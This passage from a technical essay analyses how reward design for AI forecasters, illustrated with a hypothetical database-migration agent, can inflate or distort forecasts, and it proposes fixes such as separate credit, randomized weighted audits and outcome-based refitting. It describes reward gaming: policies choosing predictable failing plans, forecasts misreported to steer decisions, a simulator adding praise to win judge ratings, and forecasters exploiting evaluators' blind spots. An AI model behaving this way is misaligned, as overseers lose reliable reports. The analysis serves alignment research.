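|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Judge never updated | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge updated each round | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The two trained versions improved at nearly the same rate for three rounds. Then the one with the fixed Judge levelled off, while the other kept improving through the tenth round. Chu and colleagues conclude that the Solver had reached the limit of what the fixed Judge could tell apart. Training with the fixed Judge still produced about 80% of the total improvement on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so a frozen copy may be good enough for a short training run.

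Scores from a fixed judge can also bunch together as the policy improves. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this when language models graded creative writing and role-play. If the database agent's copy gives four plans forecasts between 0.97 and 0.98, the differences may be mostly noise. That noise would affect training as strongly as real differences once the algorithm divides the advantages by their spread. Every five training steps, *EvoRS* tests candidate replacements for its reward system on recent responses, and it keeps the current system if none does better.

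A fixed judge can stay accurate as the policy improves. *Large Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that judge how a robot's task is progressing. One that compares different moments in a task had a directional accuracy of 85.2% on attempts from before reinforcement learning and 85.5% on those from afterwards. The improved policy reached successful states more often, and the fixed model apparently judged these at least as well. Developers therefore need to measure whether a frozen copy is getting worse on new plans rather than assume that it is.

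### Refreshing without importing the bias

The simplest way to refresh the frozen copy is to replace it with the current policy. The new copy should have learned more about the kinds of plans the policy now writes, but it also carries over any inflation that the policy's forecasts picked up during training. The reward doesn't act directly on those forecasts while the frozen copy does the grading, but spillover can still raise them.

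Suppose each round of training raises the policy's forecasts for a given plan by $d = 0.03$, and the plans' true chances stay the same. If the first copy has a bias of $b_0$, the copy after $n$ refreshes has a bias of

$$b_n = b_0 + nd$$

After ten refreshes, the bias has grown by 0.30, so forecasts that started out accurate for plans with a true chance of 0.70 would reach 1.00. Within each round, changes in the forecaster don't raise any plan's reward, so checking a single round would reveal no problem.

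Slow averaging delays this increase but doesn't prevent it. If the policy's forecasts rise by the same amount with each update, the copy's forecasts eventually rise at the same rate, $(1 - \alpha)/\alpha$ updates behind. This assumes that forecasts average the way weights do, which is only roughly true. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the copy lags by 99 updates. If the policy's forecasts rise by 0.0001 per update, they will be 0.30 too high after 3,000 updates, and the copy's will be 0.29 too high.

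Another way to refresh the copy is to refit it on realized outcomes. Suppose developers start from the current policy, as before, but then train the new copy on enough outcomes to remove a fraction $\lambda$ of its bias:

$$b_{n+1} = (1 - \lambda)(b_n + d)$$

The bias then settles at $(1 - \lambda)d/\lambda$ instead of growing without limit. The table assumes $b_0 = 0$ and $d = 0.03$.

| Refreshes | Bias when copying the policy | Bias when refitting removes half |
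|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

Developers could also refit the previous frozen copy instead of the current policy, which would keep the policy's drift out of the forecaster. The refitted copy would then have to learn about new kinds of plans entirely from their outcomes.

If outcomes are scarce, the database agent's developers might try the method that Chu and colleagues use to update their Judge. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how a model produced it. For instance, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's because only the Solver trains to answer the tasks. The Judge's scores aren't used to choose the better answer, so its biases don't feed back into the labels. The developers could similarly remove the backup step from a plan and train the forecaster to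 rate the original higher.

These labels can be wrong. One type of pair assumes that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in one go. An outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the label in only 21% of such pairs in the first round, though agreement later rose to 70–80%.

Even perfect labels wouldn't remove optimism bias, because the Judge's training loss depends only on the difference between two scores:

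$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(J(y^+) - J(y^-)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the Judge's score, $y^+$ is the better answer, $y^-$ is the worse one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the loss, so a forecaster trained this way could learn to rank plans correctly while overestimating all of them.

### Refitting a robot's forecaster

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests refitting on real robots. Its reward model, which is separate from the policy, is a true forecaster because it uses a task description and recent camera images to estimate the probability that the robot will eventually succeed. The experiment compares a fixed forecaster with a refitted one, and neither is a copy of the policy.

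The forecaster learns from finished attempts, both successful and failed. Its loss is the squared difference between its forecast at step $t$ and a target:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} z & \text{if the attempt ends at step } t \\ \hat{p}_{\phi^-}(x_t^+) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Before an attempt ends, the target is the forecast $\hat{p}$ from a second copy of the forecaster, with weights $\phi^-$, after it sees one more image. Information about the outcome therefore spreads backward from the last step to earlier ones. The second copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the main forecaster's. Here the copy keeps the targets stable and doesn't set the policy's reward. Wu and colleagues also give some failed attempts "soft" targets, which may make the forecasts somewhat too high.

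The policy's reward at each step is $\hat{p} - 1$, the negative of the forecast chance of failure. Rewarding $\hat{p}$ itself would have favoured long attempts, because each extra step would have added to the total reward.

Wu and colleagues' method, RL with Evolving Rewards (RLER), alternates between refitting the forecaster on the policy's latest attempts and training the policy on the new forecasts. They compared it with training on a fixed forecaster, using the same accumulated attempts and policy-training budget. Across the real-world tasks, RLER's overall success rate was 20 to 26 percentage points higher than the initial policy's and 8 to 12 points higher than with the fixed forecaster. In conditions unlike those in training, RLER beat the fixed forecaster by 15 to 20 points.

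These results support refitting, but they measure how well the robots performed, not how optimistic the forecasts were. The fixed forecaster may have overestimated the new policy's chances, or it may have become worse at telling good actions from bad ones. Each robot attempt is also short, so each refit can use attempts by a recent version of the policy, which the database agent's 90-day outcomes would not allow.

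## Scoring forecasts only against realized outcomes

In Wu and colleagues' robot experiment, the forecaster learned from finished attempts and never from the policy's reward. Developers can apply the same rule to any forecaster, including a language model that writes both the plan and the forecast. They would train the forecast only on its proper score against the realized outcome, and use the evaluator's grade only to train the plan.

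This is separate credit with a strict condition, because a forecast causes no update until its outcome is known.

Adding an accuracy penalty to a shared reward is a weaker remedy. It leaves forecasts too high by $\alpha/(2\beta)$ and can also train the policy to choose worse plans.

### How an accuracy penalty can favour failure

On average, the penalty is $\beta(q - p)^2 + \beta p(1 - p)$. An accurate forecast removes the first term. The second term measures how uncertain the plan's outcome is, so the policy can reduce it only by choosing a more predictable plan, whether that plan almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

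Suppose $\alpha = 1$, and the agent can write either a plan with a 0.50 chance of success or one with a 0.10 chance. The table gives each plan's best-scoring forecast and its average reward, which trains the agent's choice between the plans.

| Reward | Forecast for the 0.50 plan | Forecast for the 0.10 plan | Reward for the 0.50 plan | Reward for the 0.10 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
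| Shared, $\beta = 2.5$ | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Shared, $\beta = 5$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| Separate credit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Above $\beta = 2.5$, the shared reward favours the plan that fails nine times in ten. In general, if a better plan has chance $p_1$ and a worse one $p_2$, and neither forecast reaches the cap, the better plan earns more by

$$(p_1 - p_2)\left[\alpha - \beta(1 - p_1 - p_2)\right]$$

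With $\beta = 5$, this is negative whenever the two chances add up to less than 0.80.

The database agent's usual plans have chances of success of about 0.70 to 0.85, so the penalty would not reverse its choice between two such plans. But the agent can always write a plan that is certain to fail. Such a plan with a forecast of 0.10 earns $0.10 - 5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, while a plan with a 0.70 chance and a forecast of 0.80 averages −0.30. Similarly, the model in Li and colleagues' experiment gave a useless answer and stated a confidence near zero.

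To rule this out for every pair of plans, developers must keep $\beta$ no larger than $\alpha$, because both plans' true chances can be close to zero. The bias before the cap is then at least 0.50, so every plan with a true chance of 0.50 or more gets a forecast of 1.00. A $\beta$ small enough to rule out bad choices of plan therefore makes the forecasts badly inaccurate.

Assigning credit separately avoids both problems in this example. The accuracy score trains the forecasts toward 0.50 and 0.10, and the plan's tokens are trained only on the grade, which is higher for the 0.50 plan.

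### Rewarding correct answers and accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues use a single shared reward that doesn't inflate forecasts. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

$$r = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is its stated confidence. The favourable term is the outcome $y$, not the forecast $q$, so a higher confidence earns more only if it is more accurate.

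Their theorem has two parts. First, the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true chance of being correct. Second, if each answer is given its accurate confidence, the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward, because an answer with an accurate confidence of $p$ has an expected reward of $p - p(1 - p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$.

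The result extends to other proper scoring rules if they are bounded and correctness has enough weight. It fails for the logarithmic score. On average, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct gains 0.50 for correctness and loses 0.69 for uncertainty, for a net score of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores 0. More weight on correctness would fix this case, but not cases where the honest answer is much less likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues also warn that training on calibration alone can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

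RLCR gives a weak incentive to improve on hard problems. Raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the average reward by 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. That may be one reason RLCR was less accurate than separate rewards in Ma and colleagues' comparison.

To test the method, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed at least one of the two relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

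| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On mathematics, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The separate confidence model, which was trained only to predict whether finished answers were correct, also reached 0.10. So a forecaster with its own weights did nearly as well as one that shared the policy's weights, but this required running a second large model.

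The reward improved calibration much more than prompting did. Asking the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis. On unfamiliar datasets, though, the RLCR model was still overconfident, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 1.

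RLCR needs the outcome of every answer during training. If the database agent's developers had outcomes that quickly, they could grade the plans on those outcomes and wouldn't need forecasts. They could use RLCR on tasks with quick results, but nobody knows how well calibration on such tasks would carry over to forecasts about the 90 days after a migration.

### Forecasts for plans that nobody carries out

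Developers could wait for outcomes and score forecasts only against them. But if the company uses the forecasts to choose between plans, only the chosen plan produces an outcome. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule then no longer ensures that honest forecasts earn the best expected score.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). In a version for the database agent, a staged plan has a 0.50 chance of success and a quick plan has a 0.25 chance. The company carries out the plan with the higher forecast, and the forecaster receives a reward of $-(q - y)^2$ for that plan, where $q$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the forecaster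 reports 0.50 and 0.25, the company chooses the staged plan and the average reward is −0.25. If it lowers the staged plan's forecast to 0.20 and leaves the other at 0.25, the company chooses the quick plan and the average reward is about −0.19.

The forecaster is not penalized for the false forecast of 0.20, because nobody finds out what the staged plan would have done. It also scores better because the quick plan's outcome is easier to predict.

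Monitoring the optimism bias wouldn't reveal that the success rate has fallen from 50% to 25%. The forecast for the quick plan is accurate, so the average of $q - y$ over completed migrations is zero.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honesty the only best strategy if the decision maker uses the forecasts without randomness. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) extended the analysis to decision markets, where experts publicly revise forecasts of each option's outcome. Each expert earns a score for improving on the previous forecast, and the decision maker uses the final forecasts to choose an option.

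In their example, a company chooses between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert corrects the solar forecast honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns 0 for leaving the wind forecast unchanged. If the expert also claims wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, but the company has made the worse investment.

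### Choosing at random and weighting the scores

Chen and colleagues show that a decision market can reliably reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same score from any forecast. The same forecast is therefore best for both, even though at least one of them doesn't believe it.

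Their remedy is to choose at random and divide each score by the probability of the chosen option. If $R(a)$ is the probability of choosing option $a$, the average score becomes

$$\sum_a R(a) \, \frac{S(q_a, p_a)}{R(a)} = \sum_a S(q_a, p_a)$$

where $S(q_a, p_a)$ is the average score of forecast $q_a$ when the true chance is $p_a$. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster earns the same on average as if the company had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If every question might be the one, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

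Suppose the company carries out the migration plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time.

| Forecasts for the staged and quick plans | Score if the higher forecast always wins | Score with random choice, no weights | Score with random choice and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 (honest) | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.44 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 (misleading) | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.53 |

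Random choice alone isn't enough, because the misleading forecasts still score better. With weights, the honest forecasts do.

However, carrying out the quick plan 10% of the time lowers the company's success rate from 50% to 47.5%. The company could do so less often, but a plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being carried out would need a weight of 1,000, so a few rare outcomes would dominate the training. Some plans are also too dangerous to try even once.

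The approach can work with learning agents. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used scores of this kind in simulations to train several agents, each with part of the information needed for a decision. In a contextual bandit problem, a learner sees a situation, picks one option and observes only that option's result, much as the company observes only the migration it carries out.

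### Rewarding the forecaster for good decisions

A company that can't choose at random could reward the forecaster for the result of the chosen plan. Boeken and colleagues call this a utility score and credit Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) with showing that it is proper when the decision maker picks the action with the highest forecast utility. In the migration example, the utility is 1 for success and 0 for an outage. Honest forecasts lead to the staged plan and score 0.50 on average, while the misleading ones lead to the quick plan and score 0.25.

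A utility score rewards forecasts only for leading to the right choice. Forecasts of 1.00 and 0.90 would also lead to the staged plan and earn 0.50, so the score wouldn't correct any overconfidence the forecaster already had.

Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small accuracy score:

$$S = U(a, y) + \Delta \cdot S'(q_a, y)$$

Here $U$ is the utility, $S'$ is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, and $\Delta$ must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two actions. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and $S' = 1 - (q - y)^2$, the expected reward is $0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.65$ for honest forecasts and 0.41 for the misleading ones. The weighted accuracy score is too small to make a worse plan worthwhile, but it still makes the honest forecast the best one for the chosen plan.

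The developers would have to know in advance the smallest difference in the chance of success between plans. If two plans have chances of 0.84 and 0.85, $\Delta$ must be below 0.01, and the accuracy signal would be hard to detect among the random successes and failures. A utility score also rewards the forecaster for some outcomes over others, which Bengio and colleagues designed their disinterested predictor to avoid.

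Another approach is to make forecasters compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) combines a zero-sum score, in which one forecaster's gain is another's loss, with a decision maker who acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one forecaster gives the staged plan 0.20 and its rival gives it 0.50. The company acts on the 0.50 and carries out the staged plan, and the forecaster that said 0.20 scores 0.09 worse than its rival. The paper proves that the decision maker chooses the best option in any equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts while the others keep theirs.

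That proof covers incentives, not honest errors. When forecasts contain random errors, acting on the most favourable forecast strengthens the selection effect, as it did with the groups of networks in Pacchiano and colleagues' experiment.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Both the misleading forecasts and the preference for predictable failure arise because the Brier score includes $p(1 - p)$ on average. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of that term, so that the forecaster's average penalty is only $(q - p)^2$. An honest forecast then receives no penalty on average, whether or not the plan's outcome is predictable.

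To make the estimate, the developers need at least two outcomes for each action they score. If $n$ trials of the same plan have a success rate of $\hat{p}$, the estimated loss is

$$(\hat{p} - q)^2 - \frac{\hat{p}(1 - \hat{p})}{n - 1}$$

This estimate is correct on average even with few trials, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, if seven of ten trials succeed and the forecast was 0.80, the estimate is $0.010 - 0.023 = -0.013$, although the true loss can't be negative.

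A shared reward that used this loss would no longer favour predictable failure. Below the cap, a plan with its best-scoring forecast would receive a reward of $\alpha p + \alpha^2/(4\beta)$, which always rises with $p$. The forecasts would still be too high by $\alpha/(2\beta)$, because the reward would rise with the forecast.

### Training on recorded plans

The simplest way to prevent forecasts from steering the choice may be to treat the choice as fixed when training the forecaster. If $P(a)$ is the probability that the company chooses plan $a$ after seeing the forecasts, the gradient of the average score has two parts:

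$$\nabla \sum_a P(a) \, S(q_a, p_a) = \sum_a P(a) \, \nabla S(q_a, p_a) + \sum_a S(q_a, p_a) \, \nabla P(a)$$

The $\nabla S$ term makes the forecasts more accurate. The $\nabla P$ term rewards forecasts that lead the company to choose a plan whose outcome is easy to predict. If the developers fit a forecasting network to a record of past plans and outcomes, only the $\nabla S$ term remains.

If a language model's written forecasts influenced the choice of plan, reinforcing them can also train the model to steer such choices. Developers can avoid this by showing the model a recorded plan that a company chose long ago, having it write several new forecasts, and reinforcing the ones closest to the known outcome. The company has already made its choice, so the new forecasts can't affect it.

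New forecasts also avoid a problem with missing scores. Suppose the software scores each forecast separately and records a zero for every rejected plan. A plan with a 0.50 chance of success competes with one whose forecast is 0.55. An honest forecast gets the plan rejected and scores zero. Under the score $1 - (q - y)^2$, a forecast of 0.60 gets the plan accepted and scores 0.74 on average, so training inflates the forecast. Under $-(q - y)^2$, the same forecast averages −0.26, so training favours rejection. Adding 1 to a proper score normally doesn't change which forecast scores best, but here it reverses the bias because rejected plans still score zero.

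Boeken and colleagues prove that fitting conditional forecasts to recorded data produces correct forecasts that remain stable when developers retrain on the results. They assume that a forecast affects the outcome only through the action. This assumption fails if the company assigns its best engineers to migrations with high forecasts. The developers would then have to forecast the outcome for each combination of plan and team.

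Without such conditions, a correct forecast may not exist. In Boeken and colleagues' example, officials introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing prevents those infections. A high forecast is therefore followed by few infections and a low one by many. Separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing can both be correct.

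Fitting forecasts to recorded outcomes can't correct forecasts that underrate a kind of plan the company never tries, because those plans have no recorded outcomes. The developers therefore still need to try some rejected plans.

### Random audits

Following every migration for 90 days may be too expensive. The developers could instead audit a random 5% of plans and multiply each audited score by 20. The expected score would be the same as if they audited every plan, but the scores would be much noisier.

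If a plan has a 0.70 chance of success and the forecast is 0.70, the Brier score is 0.09 after a success and 0.49 after an outage. The score averages 0.21, with a variance of 0.034. Under the audit, 95% of plans contribute zero, and the scores of the rest are multiplied by 20, so each contributes 1.8 or 9.8. The average stays at 0.21, but the variance rises to 1.51, about 45 times as large. Subtracting 0.21 from each audited score before multiplying reduces the variance to 0.67.

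If all plans are equally likely to be audited and the accuracy score alone trains the forecasts, the developers can train on the audited plans without weights. Weights matter when the probabilities differ, for example if the company carries out every accepted plan but tries only 5% of the rejected ones on test systems. Without a weight of 20 on each rejected plan that is tried, training would mostly fit the kinds of plans that already receive high forecasts.

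The software should pick the audited plans after the agent has submitted its forecasts. If the agent could tell which plans the developers would audit, it could learn to give accurate forecasts only for those.

Audits also measure the bias directly. If 70% of plans succeed, the developers need about 340 audited outcomes to distinguish an average exaggeration of 0.05 from chance (by two standard errors). At a 5% audit rate, collecting that many takes about 6,700 plans.

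### Late outcomes and short-term substitutes

A delay in learning the outcome doesn't bias the score, but it makes the training data old. If a migration's outcome is known only after 90 days, the developers can have the current model forecast it again and score the new forecast immediately. They must hide everything that happened after the original plan from the model, or it may learn to look up the result instead of forecasting it.

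Another option is to score forecasts against an earlier result, such as whether the first week passes without an outage. If 95% of migrations pass the first week but only 70% last the full 90 days, a forecaster trained on the first week will learn to predict 0.95. As a 90-day forecast, that is biased upward by 0.25, even though the scoring rule is proper.

The developers could use old records to convert first-week forecasts into 90-day forecasts. Suppose 73% of migrations that pass the first week last 90 days, and 10% of the others still count as successes because the company ignores a minor early outage. A 95% forecast of passing the first week then converts to $0.95 \times 0.73 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.70$. But if the converted forecast determines the grade, the policy can learn to postpone risky steps until the eighth day. More migrations then pass the first week, but the 90-day success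 rate doesn't improve, so the old conversion becomes too optimistic.

Evaluators could also score the reasoning behind a forecast. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this for a 35-billion-parameter model that researches and forecasts real events, in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They argue that outcomes arrive too slowly and that scoring on them can reward lucky guesses. Existing agents made 150 attempts at 30 questions, and forecasts with detected reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without.

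A judge model that isn't shown the outcome scores each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and record of earlier findings. Serious errors, such as invented facts, earn a reward of −1. Chai and colleagues trained two versions with different reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The table gives their Brier scores on questions that have since resolved, where lower is better.

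| Model | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Trained with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Trained with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |

These results suggest that rewarding good research can improve forecasts without waiting for outcomes. But the main comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcomes, and the gains on Polymarket, a prediction market, are small for a sample of 126 questions. With both algorithms, the model's accuracy on those questions fell slightly, from 77.8% to 77.0%.

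Chai and colleagues prove that such scores make training less noisy without changing its average direction if the judge is calibrated, meaning that its score for each stage equals the average final reward given everything the agent has done so far. Such a judge would itself be a good forecaster. If the judge overrated confident reasoning, training would push the forecasts upward again.

### When the outcome is someone's judgment

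Some outcomes are hard to measure, so a person or model has to judge what happened or how well a prediction matches it. Training can then teach the forecaster to make predictions that the judge rates highly, even if they are inaccurate.

The Qwen Team saw this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a language model that simulates the computer systems an agent works with. Given an agent's action, it predicts what the system would return, such as a terminal command's output or the next screen. During reinforcement learning, a judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

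The simulator learned to add praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its ratings without making its predictions more accurate. The effect closely resembles trained inflation, because the predictions became more favourable even though the developers wanted only accuracy.

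The Qwen Team used three safeguards:

- For some of the data, a program checks the prediction against a rule and returns 0 or 1, which praise can't change.
- The judge treats content with only one correct form as right only if it matches exactly.
- The software extracts the predicted output and hides the simulator's reasoning from the judge, so praise in the reasoning has no effect.

The judge's rating and the program's check are each worth up to 25 points, and the team combined them at a ratio of 9 to 1. If those are weights in a single reward, the check may be too weak to stop all self-praise. A phrase that raised all five ratings by one point would add $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the reward, while failing the check would subtract $0.1 \times 25 = 2.5$. Still, the team reports that training with the combined reward was stable.

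They also compared predictions with reality more directly, by showing a judge the true output and having it choose whether the current or the original model's prediction was closer. Training was slow, partly because the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. The database agent's developers can avoid this difficulty by asking for the probability of a precisely defined event that software can check, such as more than 1% of requests failing in any hour.

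Even then, the record may contain errors. Suppose the monitoring software randomly misses 20% of outages. If 70% of migrations really succeed, the record will list 76% as successes, and a properly scored forecaster will learn to answer 0.76. Developers who know the error rate can recover the true success rate by computing $(0.76 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.70$.

Predictable errors are harder to handle. Suppose the operations team reviews each migration but consistently misses nighttime outages. A forecaster can learn which plans would cause these outages and give those plans high forecasts, because the team will record them as successes. Its forecasts will match the team's reviews but still be too optimistic about the database.

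*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that if an evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all conditions will report what the evaluator would believe. If the feedback is correct, honest reporting is one of the best strategies, though it may not be the only one. Real agents don't perform optimally in all conditions, so they may not learn to predict a rare mistake, but they are more likely to learn it with more training and greater capability.

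The developers can combine cheap reviews with careful audits. Let $m$ be the team's verdict, $y$ the true outcome from a full investigation, and $\rho$ the share of migrations that they investigate at random. They train the forecaster on the target

$$\tilde{y} = m + \frac{B}{\rho}(y - m)$$

where $B$ is 1 for an investigated migration and 0 otherwise. The average of this target equals the true success rate, however biased the reviews are.

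Suppose the team records 80% of migrations as successes when only 70% are, because it misses a third of the outages. With a 5% audit rate, most targets are the team's verdicts. An investigation that uncovers a missed outage produces a target of $1 + 20 \times (0 - 1) = -19$, which happens for one migration in 200. These targets bring the average down from 0.80 to 0.70. Squared error can use targets outside the range from 0 to 1 because the forecast that minimizes it is the average of the targets.

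This method slows learning, because the variance of the targets is about ten times that of the true outcomes. It also corrects only the mistakes that investigators find. If they also overlook outages at night, the forecaster will learn to overlook them.
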